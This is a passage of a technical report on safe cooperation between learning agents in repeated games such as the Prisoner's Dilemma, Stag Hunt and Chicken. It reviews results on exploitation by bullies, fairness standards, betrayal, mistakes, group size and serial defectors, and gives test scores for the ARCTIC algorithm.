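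Their main result, Theorem 4.7, shows that this isn't enough. It uses a game in which each player chooses one of N actions, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For any learning algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended partner against which her long-run average falls short of her best fixed action by at least

½[(N − 2)/N − δ′]².

Here δ′ is an arbitrarily small positive number used in the proof and is unrelated to the discount factor. When δ′ is close to zero, the shortfall per round is about 0.06 with three actions, 0.32 with ten and 0.48 with 100, out of a maximum payoff of 1.

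The proof catches Alice whether or not she stops experimenting:

- If she eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly done so. From then on, he rewards only the action she was least likely to settle on. With ten actions, she loses at least about 0.8 per round.
- If she never settles, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each action and starts matching it only after that. She keeps leaving just before her patience would have paid off, and with ten actions she loses about 0.9 per round.

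An algorithm that decides at random whether to settle can reduce these losses but can't eliminate them, which gives the lower figures in the theorem.

Alice falls short in her average payoff over an endless game, where any one-time loss shrinks to zero, so greater patience doesn't help. A larger risk budget doesn't help either, because the theorem doesn't require Alice to be safe. She loses the payoff because she can't find out what Bob will reward.

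However, the bound requires at least three actions, so it doesn't apply to the two-action games used here. It also assumes that Bob knows Alice's algorithm in detail and uses that knowledge to frustrate a goal they share. Against some algorithms that may or may not settle, no computer program could carry out Bob's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a learning program could succeed against every open-ended partner that is itself a program.

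They suggest ruling out such partners by assuming that people and programs adapt only for good reason. For example, Bob might choose the simplest of the strategies that do best against what he expects Alice to do. If he is sure she will always play a1, he has no reason to use grim trigger, because always playing b1 is simpler and does equally well. Another option is to assume that Bob reasons only a few steps ahead about how Alice will respond to him.

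### Learning the partner's conventions

Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek later developed the idea of a reasonable partner in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023). They call a group of agents "socially intelligent" if it meets two conditions. First, each agent must do nearly as well against any partner as the best fixed action would have done against that partner's actual moves. Second, when two agents from the group play each other, they must do about as well as in some efficient equilibrium of the one-round game.

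These assumptions suit the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the first condition leads both agents to defect.

Even in suitable games, a group can be closed to outsiders. Its members might open with a secret code and treat anyone who gets it wrong as a stranger. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, calculate how often such a code can keep an outsider out. With two actions and a five-round code, there are 1,024 possible opening sequences for the pair. If all are equally likely, an outsider with no information fails 97% of the time, and one with records of half the sequences still fails 48% of the time.

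The 2024 paper therefore lets the agent study records of the group's members playing each other. The agent then follows a method called imitate-then-commit:

1. It uses the records to imitate a member for the first part of the game.
2. It works out how the two players have been acting together on average.
3. It chooses a strategy to which the partner's best reply earns the partner about as much as before, or more.
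4. It plays that strategy for the rest of the game.

The agent needs only enough records to imitate the opening. That is far fewer than it would need for the whole game, but the number can still be enormous. With two actions, one type of player and a five-round opening, about 17 million recorded games are enough to keep the imitation term in the paper's error bound below 0.1. For a ten-round opening, the figure is about 100 billion. These are worst-case figures, and the agent would need fewer records to imitate a group with simple habits.

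A designer who cares about safety should also check whose payoff the guarantee protects. Loftin and colleagues measure how far the partner's payoff, not the agent's, falls short of an efficient outcome. They expect outcomes that are good for the partner to usually be good for the agent too, but an agent that let its partner exploit it could still get a perfect score on this measure.

### Bullies

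A partner can exploit an agent without pushing it below its security value. Suppose the partner in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example cooperates in two of every five rounds as long as the agent cooperates in all five, but defects forever if the agent ever defects. If the agent accepts these terms, it averages 0.30 and the partner averages 0.90. Under full cooperation, each would average 0.75.

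In a long game, the agent does best to accept, because refusing leaves it with 0.25. Its risk budget doesn't protect it either. If the partner cooperates in the first two of every five rounds, the agent wins 1.0 and then loses 0.75, so its budget keeps growing. The agent is no less safe, but it has lost 90% of its gain from cooperation, and a longer game doesn't reduce that share. Roman and colleagues concede that their method allows this.

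The problem is worse in Chicken, a game in which two players head for a collision and each wants the other to give way. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) uses these payoffs.

| | Partner yields | Partner insists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Agent insists | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

The agent can guarantee its security value of 0.25 by always yielding. A perfectly safe agent is therefore ideal for a bully to exploit. The bully always insists and earns 1, while the agent yields and earns 0.25. An agent that learns the best reply to its partner also ends up yielding to the bully and earning 0.25.

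The players could instead take turns yielding, or flip a coin to decide who yields, and average 0.625 each. DiGiovanni and Tewari use this outcome, called the egalitarian solution, as their standard of fairness. It maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains above their security values.

### An algorithm that resists bullies

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), tries to adapt to different partners without rewarding bullies. It is designed for three classes of partner, with a different target for each:

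- A bounded-memory partner follows a fixed rule based on the last K rounds. LAFF aims to do as well as the best reply to that rule.
- A follower learns the best reply to the agent once the agent's behaviour settles, provided that the reply meets the follower's own standard of fairness. LAFF aims for the fair share if the follower insists on one, and for the largest share it can enforce if the follower accepts anything.
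- An adversarial partner may do anything. LAFF aims for its security value.

LAFF starts with the approach that could earn the most and moves to the next when its average payoff stays too far below the current target. It first tries to learn a best reply, then to impose a deal in its own favour, then to enforce the fair deal, and finally to play safe. Along the way, it tries several more times to learn a best reply. LAFF therefore imposes a deal in its own favour on partners that don't insist on a fair one.

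While LAFF is learning a best reply, it regularly checks whether its payoff is well below a fairness threshold. If so, it treats the partner as a bully and starts enforcing the fair deal. While playing safe, it makes a similar check for whether the partner is getting more than its fair share.

When a partner in Chicken always insists, LAFF yields only half the time. This lowers the partner's average payoff from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.625 it would earn by taking turns. This gives a partner that can learn, or a designer who knows how LAFF works, a reason to accept taking turns.

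If the partner can't change, resisting leaves LAFF with an average of 0.125, half its security value, for the rest of the game. An agent can deter bullies in Chicken only by giving up the guarantee that this report calls safety, and its shortfall per round against such a partner doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

### When a fair deal is enforceable

To enforce a deal, the agent must be able to make breaking it unprofitable. DiGiovanni and Tewari let the agent punish for up to K rounds by holding the partner to its security value. A deal is enforceable if

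K·u₂ ≥ K·v₂ + r + m,

where u₂ is the partner's average payoff from the deal, v₂ is its security value, r is the most it can gain by breaking the deal once, and m is a small positive margin. (They write the margin as ε, which stands for the risk budget here.) The left side is what the partner earns by keeping the deal for K rounds, and the right side is what it gets by breaking the deal and taking the punishment, plus the margin.

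In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, mutual cooperation gives u₂ = 3/4 and v₂ = 1/4. The partner gains r = 1/4 by defecting once, so the condition is K/2 ≥ 1/4 + m, and one round of punishment is enough for any margin m up to 1/4. In general, with no margin, K must be at least g. So in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, one round would be enough when R was 40 or 48, but three would be needed when R was 32.

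The condition leaves out discounting. If the partner cares less about later rounds, one round of punishment deters it in the running example only if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2.

In Chicken, the fair deal needs no punishment, because a partner that breaks it immediately loses at least 0.25. This loss makes insisting a bad choice, but it doesn't stop a bully that has committed to insisting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the agent can resist a bully without risking its security value, because it punishes by defecting, which is also its safest move.

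### What LAFF achieves

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's average shortfall from its target approaches zero for all three classes of partner. Apart from logarithmic terms, the shortfall halves when the game becomes eight times as long. They also prove that if a fair deal is enforceable, a bounded-memory bully can't average more than its fair share in the long run.

LAFF's security guarantee doesn't cover adversarial partners that earn close to their fair share or more when LAFF plays safe, because LAFF may punish them as bullies. The bounded-memory class includes only partners with some chance of making every move, so it excludes grim trigger and standard tit-for-tat. The result about bullies doesn't cover a partner that changes its demands as it learns.

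LAFF was tested in 11 games of 200,000 rounds each, against copies of itself and seven other algorithms. The table shows average payoffs for some of the pairs.

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| LAFF and LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LAFF and a bully | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Q-learning and a bully | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Two bullies | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Q-learning is a standard method for learning the best reply to a partner. It earned more against the bully than LAFF did (0.68 compared with 0.55), but it also gave the bully an incentive to keep bullying. Against LAFF, the bully would have earned more by using LAFF itself. Resistance is therefore worthwhile only if it influences which algorithms other people deploy.

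Even then, LAFF isn't the only stable choice. When Q-learning is paired with a bully, neither side would gain by switching to another of the eight algorithms. LAFF also performed worse than the theory predicts in three games, where its total shortfall grew steadily against partners that weren't bullies. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the tests LAFF uses to switch approaches were hard to tune, or that it needed a longer game.

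### Partners with a different idea of fairness

A partner can refuse what the agent considers a fair deal without being a bully. Suppose two agents can choose among three deals, and each gets no more than its security value if they fail to agree.

| Deal | Agent's gain | Partner's gain | Total | Smaller gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
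| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

A utilitarian agent prefers A, which has the highest total. An agent that follows the Nash bargaining solution prefers B, which has the highest product of gains, and an egalitarian agent prefers C. If the agent is egalitarian and its partner is utilitarian, each may treat the other's proposal as a breach and punish it, even though both follow a recognised principle.

Stastny and co-authors raised this problem in 2021. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that LAFF's fixed fairness threshold can prevent it from cooperating with partners that have another reasonable standard. A lower threshold would help, but it would also let bullies exploit the agent more. In the example, an agent willing to accept a gain of 3 could agree to B or C, but a bully could then limit its gain to 3, one less than it would get under C.

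Designers can avoid the dilemma by agreeing on a standard before they deploy their agents. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché argue that designers need to coordinate on both the kind of learning algorithm their agents will use and a welfare function, which ranks possible outcomes. The paper's agents maximise the sum of the two players' payoffs and punish a partner that appears to be doing something else.

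### How to recognise each kind of partner

Some of these partners look identical until the agent does something that could damage the relationship. The next table lists behaviour that can distinguish them and what the agent risks in order to observe it.

| Partner | What to look for | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | It cooperates again one round after the agent does | At most one stake |
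| Grim trigger | After the agent's first defection, it never responds to cooperation again | All later cooperation |
| Slow forgiver | It returns after an unpredictable number of attempts | One stake per attempt |
| Fictitious play | It takes longer to respond if the agent's earlier behaviour lasted longer | One stake per round of delay |
| Bully | The agent earns slightly more than its security value while the partner earns far more than a fair share | Lost payoffs while the agent resists |
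| Partner with another fairness standard | It applies the same rule when the players' positions are reversed, even if that rule then favours the agent | Lost payoffs until the positions change |

An agent shouldn't defect just to find out whether its partner plays grim trigger. If it has already defected, by accident or out of caution, cooperating for a few rounds is a useful test. A partner that forgives half the time would ignore three cooperative rounds in a row only one time in eight.

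The last two partners in the table are hard to tell apart in a single game, because a bully can claim to be acting on principle. If the agent and its partner also play games in which the agent holds the stronger position, a utilitarian partner should accept a smaller share, while a bully will keep demanding the larger one.

Accidental defections and random strategies make all these signs less reliable. Clifton and Riché deal with this by comparing how well two models fit the partner's recent moves. In one model, the partner is learning to maximise the players' total payoff. The other can fit any behaviour. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the agent punishes the partner for one episode of 20 rounds. It announces the punishment so that the partner doesn't mistake it for a new betrayal.

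In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, these agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves. They also held up against an exploiter that knew the test and tried to defect only when it wouldn't be caught. The exploiter cooperated instead, apparently because it expected to be punished whenever it defected.

The designer must also decide how sensitive the test should be. Suppose an honest partner defects by accident in 5% of rounds, while an exploiter defects in 20%. An agent that punishes after two defections in 20 rounds will wrongly punish 26% of honest partners and miss 7% of exploiters. If it waits for a third defection, it will wrongly punish only 8% of honest partners but miss 21% of exploiters. Punishing after two defections suits an agent whose partners are likely to forgive a mistaken punishment. Waiting for a third suits an agent that may meet grim trigger,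 a strategy that never cooperates again after a defection.

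## Finding conditions that keep the conflict severe despite patience

A longer game usually makes the conflict milder because a betrayal spoils only one round for the agent, and one bad round matters less as the number of rounds grows. This reasoning fails if a betrayal does lasting damage, if both players know when the game will end, if they make mistakes, if the group is large, or if a partner can betray the agent and start again with someone else.

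### Losses that outlast the betrayal

In the cases so far, a betrayed agent could always go back to defecting and earn P in every later round. Some betrayals remove that option. A trading agent that gives a partner access to its account can lose the money it trades with, and a company that shares a secret design can't make it secret again.

Suppose a single betrayal leaves the agent with a payoff of e, which is lower than P, in every later round. In the worst case, an agent playing grim trigger gets S once and e from then on. It falls short of its security value by

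(1 − δ)(P − S) + δ(P − e).

(This formula and the figures based on it are calculated here, not taken from a published source.) As δ approaches 1, the first term shrinks to zero, but the whole expression approaches P − e. A patient agent cares more about later rounds, which the betrayal has made worse.

The table shows the effect in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. Each cell gives the worst-case loss as a share of the gain from cooperation, followed by the break-even probability p*. We assume that an agent that always defects avoids the damage.

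| Payoff after a betrayal | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1/4 (no lasting damage) | 25%; 0.50 | 5%; 0.056 | 0.5%; 0.005 | 0%; 0 |
| e = 1/8 | 38%; 0.60 | 28%; 0.24 | 25%; 0.20 | 25%; 0.20 |
| e = 0 | 50%; 0.67 | 50%; 0.37 | 50%; 0.34 | 50%; 0.33 |

In a very long game, p* approaches (P − e)/(R − e) instead of zero. When e is 0, cooperating is worthwhile only if more than a third of partners reciprocate, no matter how patient the agent is.

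A small chance of disaster has a similar effect. Suppose only 1% of betrayals do lasting damage, but the damage in each later round is ten times the gain from cooperation. The expected loss then never falls below about 10% of that gain, so p* never falls below about 0.09.

Starting with small stakes helps much less when a betrayal does lasting damage. Suppose e is 0 and the damage is proportional to the stake. If the game has an expected N rounds left, an agent loses N/4 times its stake in total from a betrayal but gains only 1/2 of its stake from a round of mutual cooperation. An agent that never risks more than it has won can therefore raise its stake by a factor of only 1 + 2/N per round. Going from 1% of the full stake to all of it takes 26 rounds if N is 10 and 233 rounds if N is 100, compared with 5 rounds without lasting damage.

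The designer can do more by limiting what a betrayal can destroy, for example with a spending cap, a backup or access that the agent can revoke. Patience also becomes useful again if the agent can recover. If e is 0 but the agent gets back to P after ten rounds, its worst-case loss at δ = 0.99 is about 5% of the gain instead of 50%.

### A last round that both players know

The last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is like a one-shot game, so a self-interested player defects. If both players foresee this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, eliminates all cooperation between players who both follow it, however long the game is.

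In a ten-round game with the running payoffs, an agent playing grim trigger can lose only 5% of the gain from cooperation. But if both agents reason backwards from the last round, they don't cooperate and lose the whole gain, which makes the conflict severe.

People don't start out behaving this way. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. They adapted p* to a game with a known number of rounds, H:

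p* = ℓ/(H − 1 − g + ℓ).

This is the earlier formula with the known length in place of the expected length, so it leaves out the option of cooperating until the last round and then defecting.

In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner. The games lasted four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easier or harder. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the harder game over eight rounds had the same p* as the easier game over four.

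| Game | p* | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Harder payoffs, 4 rounds | Highest of the four | Fell quickly to about 20% |
| Harder payoffs, 8 rounds | About 0.4 | Mostly 40% to 60% |
| Easier payoffs, 4 rounds | About 0.4 | Mostly 40% to 60% |
| Easier payoffs, 8 rounds | 0.19 | Rose to nearly 90% |

The harder eight-round game didn't produce more cooperation than the easier four-round game, as it should have if people cooperated in long games because they couldn't reason back through so many rounds. This suggests that length matters mainly because it makes cooperation more valuable.

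Cooperation still broke down, starting from the final rounds. With experience, most participants settled on a threshold strategy: they cooperated until a chosen round or until their partner defected, whichever came first, and then defected for the rest of the game. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round 5 is to defect from round 4. In the easier eight-round game, among pairs that got through the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

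Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated up to 1,000 games. First-round cooperation could stay above 80% in the easier eight-round game but soon fell below 10% in the other three. When the simulated players from the easier eight-round game faced the harder payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. These forecasts extend far beyond the 30 games people played, but they suggest good payoffs can delay unravelling for a very long time.

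An agent can also justify cooperating early even when it expects a betrayal later. In an eight-round game with the running payoffs, suppose the partner will cooperate for five rounds and then defect. Measured above mutual defection, grim trigger earns 4.5 times the one-round gain from cooperation, while always defecting earns 1.5 times.

*Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (Ismail, 2023) develops a general argument of this kind. Unlike a security value, the optimin criterion counts a deviation from the agreed strategies only if it benefits the player who deviates. It selects strategies that maximize each player's lowest payoff under such deviations.

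His example is a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1. If both players are using tit-for-tat, one can gain by defecting in the last round. The other still gets 297 from the first 99 rounds, compared with 100 if both had always defected. The guarantee is slightly lower than Ismail states, because the partner could also defect once in the middle of the game, accept the punishment and still come out ahead with 301 instead of 300. The agent would then get 296. (This correction is worked out here.)

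Optimin doesn't cover a partner that is willing to lose money to cause harm. Even against a partner that always defects, though, an agent playing tit-for-tat in this game gets 99, only 1 point less than it could have guaranteed. The more serious gap is that optimin accounts for a deviation from tit-for-tat only once, whereas a partner that expects the agent to defect in round 100 has a reason to defect in round 99.

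The simplest remedy is to keep the last round uncertain. With the running payoffs, a game that lasts ten rounds on average has the same p* as one that lasts exactly ten, but it makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. An experiment by Reuben and Suetens, described in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, supports this. Participants could choose one action in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't, and they cooperated more when the game was going to continue.

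### Mistakes and poor observation

One mistaken defection can leave two tit-for-tat players taking turns defecting. A second mistake can restore mutual cooperation, but it is equally likely to lead to mutual defection. In the running example, the players lose half the gain from cooperation in the long run, even if mistakes are very rare.

The next table shows how much of the gain two identical players keep if each accidentally makes the wrong move 1% of the time. (These figures are calculated here.)

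| Both players use | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 85% | 34% | 6% |
| Tit-for-tat | 92% | 66% | 52% |

Patience makes the conflict worse here. The first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so most short games end without one, but a long game almost certainly includes one.

People become more forgiving when errors can change their moves. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in which the computer reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8 in most treatments and told both players which moves it had carried out. Strategies that wait before punishing, or return to cooperation afterwards, accounted for about 74% of play, compared with 47% when there were no errors. Cooperation was at least as high as the survey's estimates for games without errors would predict. In some other experiments, many people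 cooperated in the first round but few pairs were still cooperating in the last.

Cooperation is much harder when players don't know what their partner has seen. In an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, the computer sometimes replaced both players' payoffs with the sucker's payoff. Participants cooperated 68% of the time when they learned afterwards about the replacement, but only 21% of the time when they had to guess whether their partner had betrayed them. Only 16 people took part, and Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that nobody knows whether theory would predict such a large drop. Still, the result suggests that keeping a shared record of errors could be an easy way to help software agents cooperate.

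A more forgiving agent is also easier to exploit, because a partner can pass off a betrayal as a mistake. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looked for strategies that solve both problems. They call a strategy a "friendly rival" if it meets two conditions:

- When both players use it, they almost always cooperate, provided that mistakes are rare enough.
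- No partner can earn a higher long-run average than the player using it.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are friendly rivals if nobody makes mistakes. Once mistakes are possible, none of the 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round qualifies. Of the 65,536 that remember two rounds, 8 do. Of those that remember three rounds, about 7 trillion do, but that is only about one in 2.6 million.

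Murase and Baek recommend one they call CAPRI, after its five rules:

- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Accept the partner's punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish a partner's defection by defecting once.
- Recover from mutual defection by cooperating when either player has just cooperated.
- In all other cases, defect.

After a mistake, the player who made it cooperates while the other defects once, and then both cooperate again. In the running example, each isolated mistake therefore halves the pair's usual gain for two rounds. With 1% errors, the pair loses roughly 2% of its gain, plus a little more from mistakes that overlap.

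The proof assumes no discounting and an error rate that approaches zero. Like tit-for-tat, CAPRI can also fall below its security value even though it never does worse than its partner. Suppose a hostile partner keeps repeating defect, cooperate, cooperate. CAPRI responds with cooperate, defect, cooperate, so both players average (S + T + R)/3. In the running example that is 0.58, which is above the security value of 0.25. With g = 1/2 and ℓ = 10, however, both players average less than P, by 250% of the gain from cooperation, for as long as the partner continues. (This calculation uses CAPRI's published table of moves but isn't in the paper.) A designer who expects hostile partners in such a game should add a risk budget that stops the agent from cooperating once its losses reach a limit.

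### Groups in which nobody can punish one member

With two players, an agent that stops cooperating hurts only its partner. In a larger group, it also hurts everyone who has been cooperating.

The standard example is the public-goods game. Each of n players either keeps a token or puts it into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor ρ, between 1 and n, and divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. A player who keeps a token gains 1 − ρ/n. If another player retaliates by keeping a token, the first defector loses ρ/n, and so does everybody else.

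The table shows these amounts for ρ = 1.6. (The calculations are original to this report.)

| Players | Gain from one defection | Loss from one player's retaliation | Rounds of retaliation needed to cancel the gain | Bystanders harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 6 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.016 | 62 | 98 |

The whole group could retaliate together, but cooperation would then end for everyone. The bystanders may also mistake the retaliation for a new betrayal and respond to it.

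Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in 1988 that repeated interaction doesn't allow reciprocity to evolve in large groups of self-interested individuals. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* later tested a family of reciprocal strategies that includes a group version of tit-for-tat. The strategies' success in the paper's simulations also depended critically on group size, and only small groups behaved much like pairs.

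One reply is that a more sophisticated strategy can overcome the problem. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020) extends the five rules to groups of any size. Players compare how often each member has defected, and those who have defected least keep punishing until the numbers are equal. Each player needs to remember 2n − 1 rounds, or seven in a group of four. Without the extra memory, a third player can't tell whether one member is correcting another's mistake or attacking.

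With one error in 10,000 moves, groups using the strategy cooperated fully 99.7% of the time with three players and 97.8% with four. The proof again assumes no discounting and vanishingly rare errors. Murase and Baek acknowledge that a realistic error rate could limit group size.

Despite those high averages, a failure can last a long time. Once the whole group is defecting, it recovers only if all but one of the players cooperate by mistake in the same round. The paper gives the chance of this as about nε^(n − 1) per round, where ε here means the error rate. With 1% errors, recovery takes on average about 50 rounds for two players, 3,300 for three and 250,000 for four. At δ = 0.99, a group of three or more that falls into mutual defection will almost certainly still be defecting when the game ends.

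Another reply is that people can punish individuals in ways that don't harm the group. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field evidence that people punish defectors even when they won't meet them again. A fine or an exclusion harms only the defector, so it doesn't weaken as the group grows.

Agents can also punish a defector in their other dealings with it. *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which groups of about 39 people alternated between a public-goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma with their two nearest neighbours. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group. Low contributors gave more to the group after both neighbours defected against them.

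These side relationships can also work against the group. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) models people who belong to both a small group and a larger one. Under a range of realistic conditions, concern for reputation in the small group undermines cooperation in the larger one. For example, an agent might protect its standing with regular partners by giving them resources it owes to the whole group.

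The evidence on whether people cooperate less in larger groups is mixed. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated more in a public-goods game but less in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. In *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?*, cooperation stayed between 66% and 72% for groups of 4 to 100. These results show many people are willing to cooperate in a large group, but Barcelo and Capraro's games were played only once, so they can't show whether reciprocity would keep cooperation going after some members defect.

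### Partners who can leave and start again

Grim trigger works as a threat only if the partner has to stay and face the punishment. If the partner can move on to someone who doesn't know its history, it can betray one agent after another. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, call such players "serial defectors". They note that AI agents such as trading bots may be able to hide their identities more easily than people can.

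An agent that cooperates with every newcomer can then lose P − S in every round. In the running example, this loss is half the gain from cooperation, whatever the discount factor.

Berker and Conitzer's remedy is to make new relationships less rewarding at first. In their example, two players can each defect, cooperate partly or cooperate fully. Each gets 4 if both defect, 5 if both cooperate partly and 8 if both cooperate fully. A player that defects gets 11 if its partner cooperates partly and 14 if its partner cooperates fully. Everyone follows the same planned sequence of actions and leaves any partner that departs from it.

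| Planned sequence | Serial defector's best average per round | Does the plan deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation from the start | 14 | No |
| One round of defection, then full cooperation | (4 + 14)/2 = 9 | No |
| One round of defection, one of partial cooperation, then full cooperation | (4 + 5 + 14)/3 = 7.67 | Yes |

A loyal player eventually gets 8 per round. In the last plan, a serial defector gets less because it has to keep repeating the unprofitable opening, which Berker and Conitzer call "hazing". For very patient players, the opening is long enough if the total payoff a player has given up before each round is greater than what it could gain by defecting in that round, with both amounts measured against the final payoff of 8.

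Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives a simple rule. Suppose each new pair defects for h rounds before it starts to cooperate. Leaving after a betrayal doesn't pay if

g ≤ δ + δ² + … + δ^h.

(This version is derived here.) In the running example, one opening round of mutual defection is enough if δ is at least 1/2. With g = 2.57, as in the laboratory games where R was 32, at least three rounds are needed, and three are enough only if δ is about 0.93 or higher. If δ is below g/(1 + g), no number of opening rounds is enough. The same limit applies to two players who can't leave each other.

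If honest pairs stay together for an average of 20 rounds, a remedy with a one-round opening loses them 5% of the gain from cooperation. Each new pair would also do better to skip the opening, since the threat of going through it with the next partner would be enough to keep both players honest. But if every pair skipped it, the threat would disappear. Designers therefore have to build the opening into their agents' rules instead of letting each pair decide.

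One player may also sacrifice more than the other during the opening. In *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker describe a game in which the effective opening that sacrifices the least payoff gives one player 5 and the other 50, before both earn 99 per round. They also cite studies in which most learning agents adopted a rule of leaving any partner that defected. That rule protects an agent from a second betrayal by the same partner, but without an opening that sacrifices payoff, it does nothing to discourage betrayal by the next partner.

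An opening in which newcomers must take a loss deters partners that want to profit, but not those that only want to do harm. In the running example, a hostile newcomer can still betray the agent every second round, for an average loss of 25% of the gain from cooperation. An agent that can't verify who its partners are should therefore keep one risk budget for all of them. If each newcomer got a fresh budget, the same attacker could keep returning as a newcomer and use up a new one each time.

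## Testing an agent against friendly and hostile partners

A trained agent may not play as its designer calculated, so the designer also has to test it. A basic test uses three partners: one that always defects, one that reciprocates and a copy of the agent. Two measures summarise the results, each expressed as a share of R − P. The first is the safety lost to the defector, as defined earlier. The second is the gain won, which is how far the agent's average payoff with a friendly partner rises above P.

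The tester should also record what the partner earned, because an agent can score well by exploiting a friendly partner instead of cooperating with it.

### ARCTIC's scores

In 2021, Roman and colleagues ran a similar test on ARCTIC, their algorithm for reinvesting what an agent has won. They trained small neural networks with A3C, a reinforcement learning method from 2016, and had them play 100 rounds at a time. The scores are averages over 300 games and three training runs.

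They compared ARCTIC with an ordinary learner, which maximised only its own reward, and with a cooperation-trained agent. The cooperation-trained agent had learned alongside partners that began to value its payoff once it cooperated often enough. The hostile partner almost always defected.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 25 points over 100 rounds, and two agents that always cooperate get 75 each. ARCTIC got 24.82 against the adversary, 57.84 with the cooperation-trained agent and 34.12 with a copy of itself. Raising its starting risk budget from 0 to 1 increased its score with the copy to 45.35 and lowered its score against the adversary by only 0.18, to 24.64.

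In the Stag Hunt, the security value is again 25, but full cooperation yields 100. Two ordinary learners got 99.53 each, but an ordinary learner got only 0.13 against the adversary because it kept cooperating. ARCTIC got 24.85 against the adversary but only 27.02 with a copy of itself. With a starting budget of 1, it got 24.60 against the adversary and 73.36 with a copy.

The table converts these scores into shares of the gain from cooperation. (The conversions and the tit-for-tat row are calculated here.)

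| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma: safety lost | Prisoner's Dilemma: gain won with a copy | Stag Hunt: safety lost | Stag Hunt: gain won with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 0% | 0% | 33% | 99% |
| Cooperation-trained agent | 30% | 60% | 33% | 98% |
| ARCTIC, no starting budget | 0.4% | 18% | 0.2% | 3% |
| ARCTIC, starting budget of 1 | 0.7% | 41% | 0.5% | 64% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.5% | 100% | 0.3% | 100% |

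Safety required little sacrifice in both games. A budget of 1 allowed ARCTIC to lose four full stakes, but it lost less than two. If every partner is either a copy or a constant defector, the starting budget gains more than it loses on average when more than 1.6% of partners are copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or more than 0.5% in the Stag Hunt.

In the Stag Hunt, ARCTIC with a starting budget scored 95.19 when paired with an ordinary learner, only about 4 points less than another ordinary learner would have scored. It loses much less to defectors than an ordinary learner does, so it's the better choice unless more than 85% of partners are ordinary learners.

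Tit-for-tat does better than any of the trained agents, though. It gets the full gain when it plays a copy of itself, and it loses less to a defector than ARCTIC does with a starting budget. The comparison is slightly unfair to ARCTIC, because a programmer can write tit-for-tat directly for a game with two labelled moves, while the networks had to learn how to play. But it shows that the trained agents' scores are far from the best possible balance between safety and cooperation.

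### Why two cautious agents stalled

When two copies of ARCTIC play each other with no starting budget, neither makes the first gift. This is clearest in the Stag Hunt, where ARCTIC cooperated readily with partners that went first. Without a starting budget, it scored 94.31 with an ordinary learner and 27.02 with a copy of itself. The game's payoffs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the partner behaved.

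Another cause of the shortfall in the Prisoner's Dilemma is ARCTIC's cooperation threshold x. Roman and colleagues set it at 0.5, so the agent learned to expect full cooperation in return for cooperating about half the time. Two agents that each cooperate in half the rounds get 50 points instead of 75, so the score of 45.35 with a starting budget is close to the most this design could achieve. A designer who wants full cooperation has to raise the threshold as well as the budget.

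### Gaps in the test

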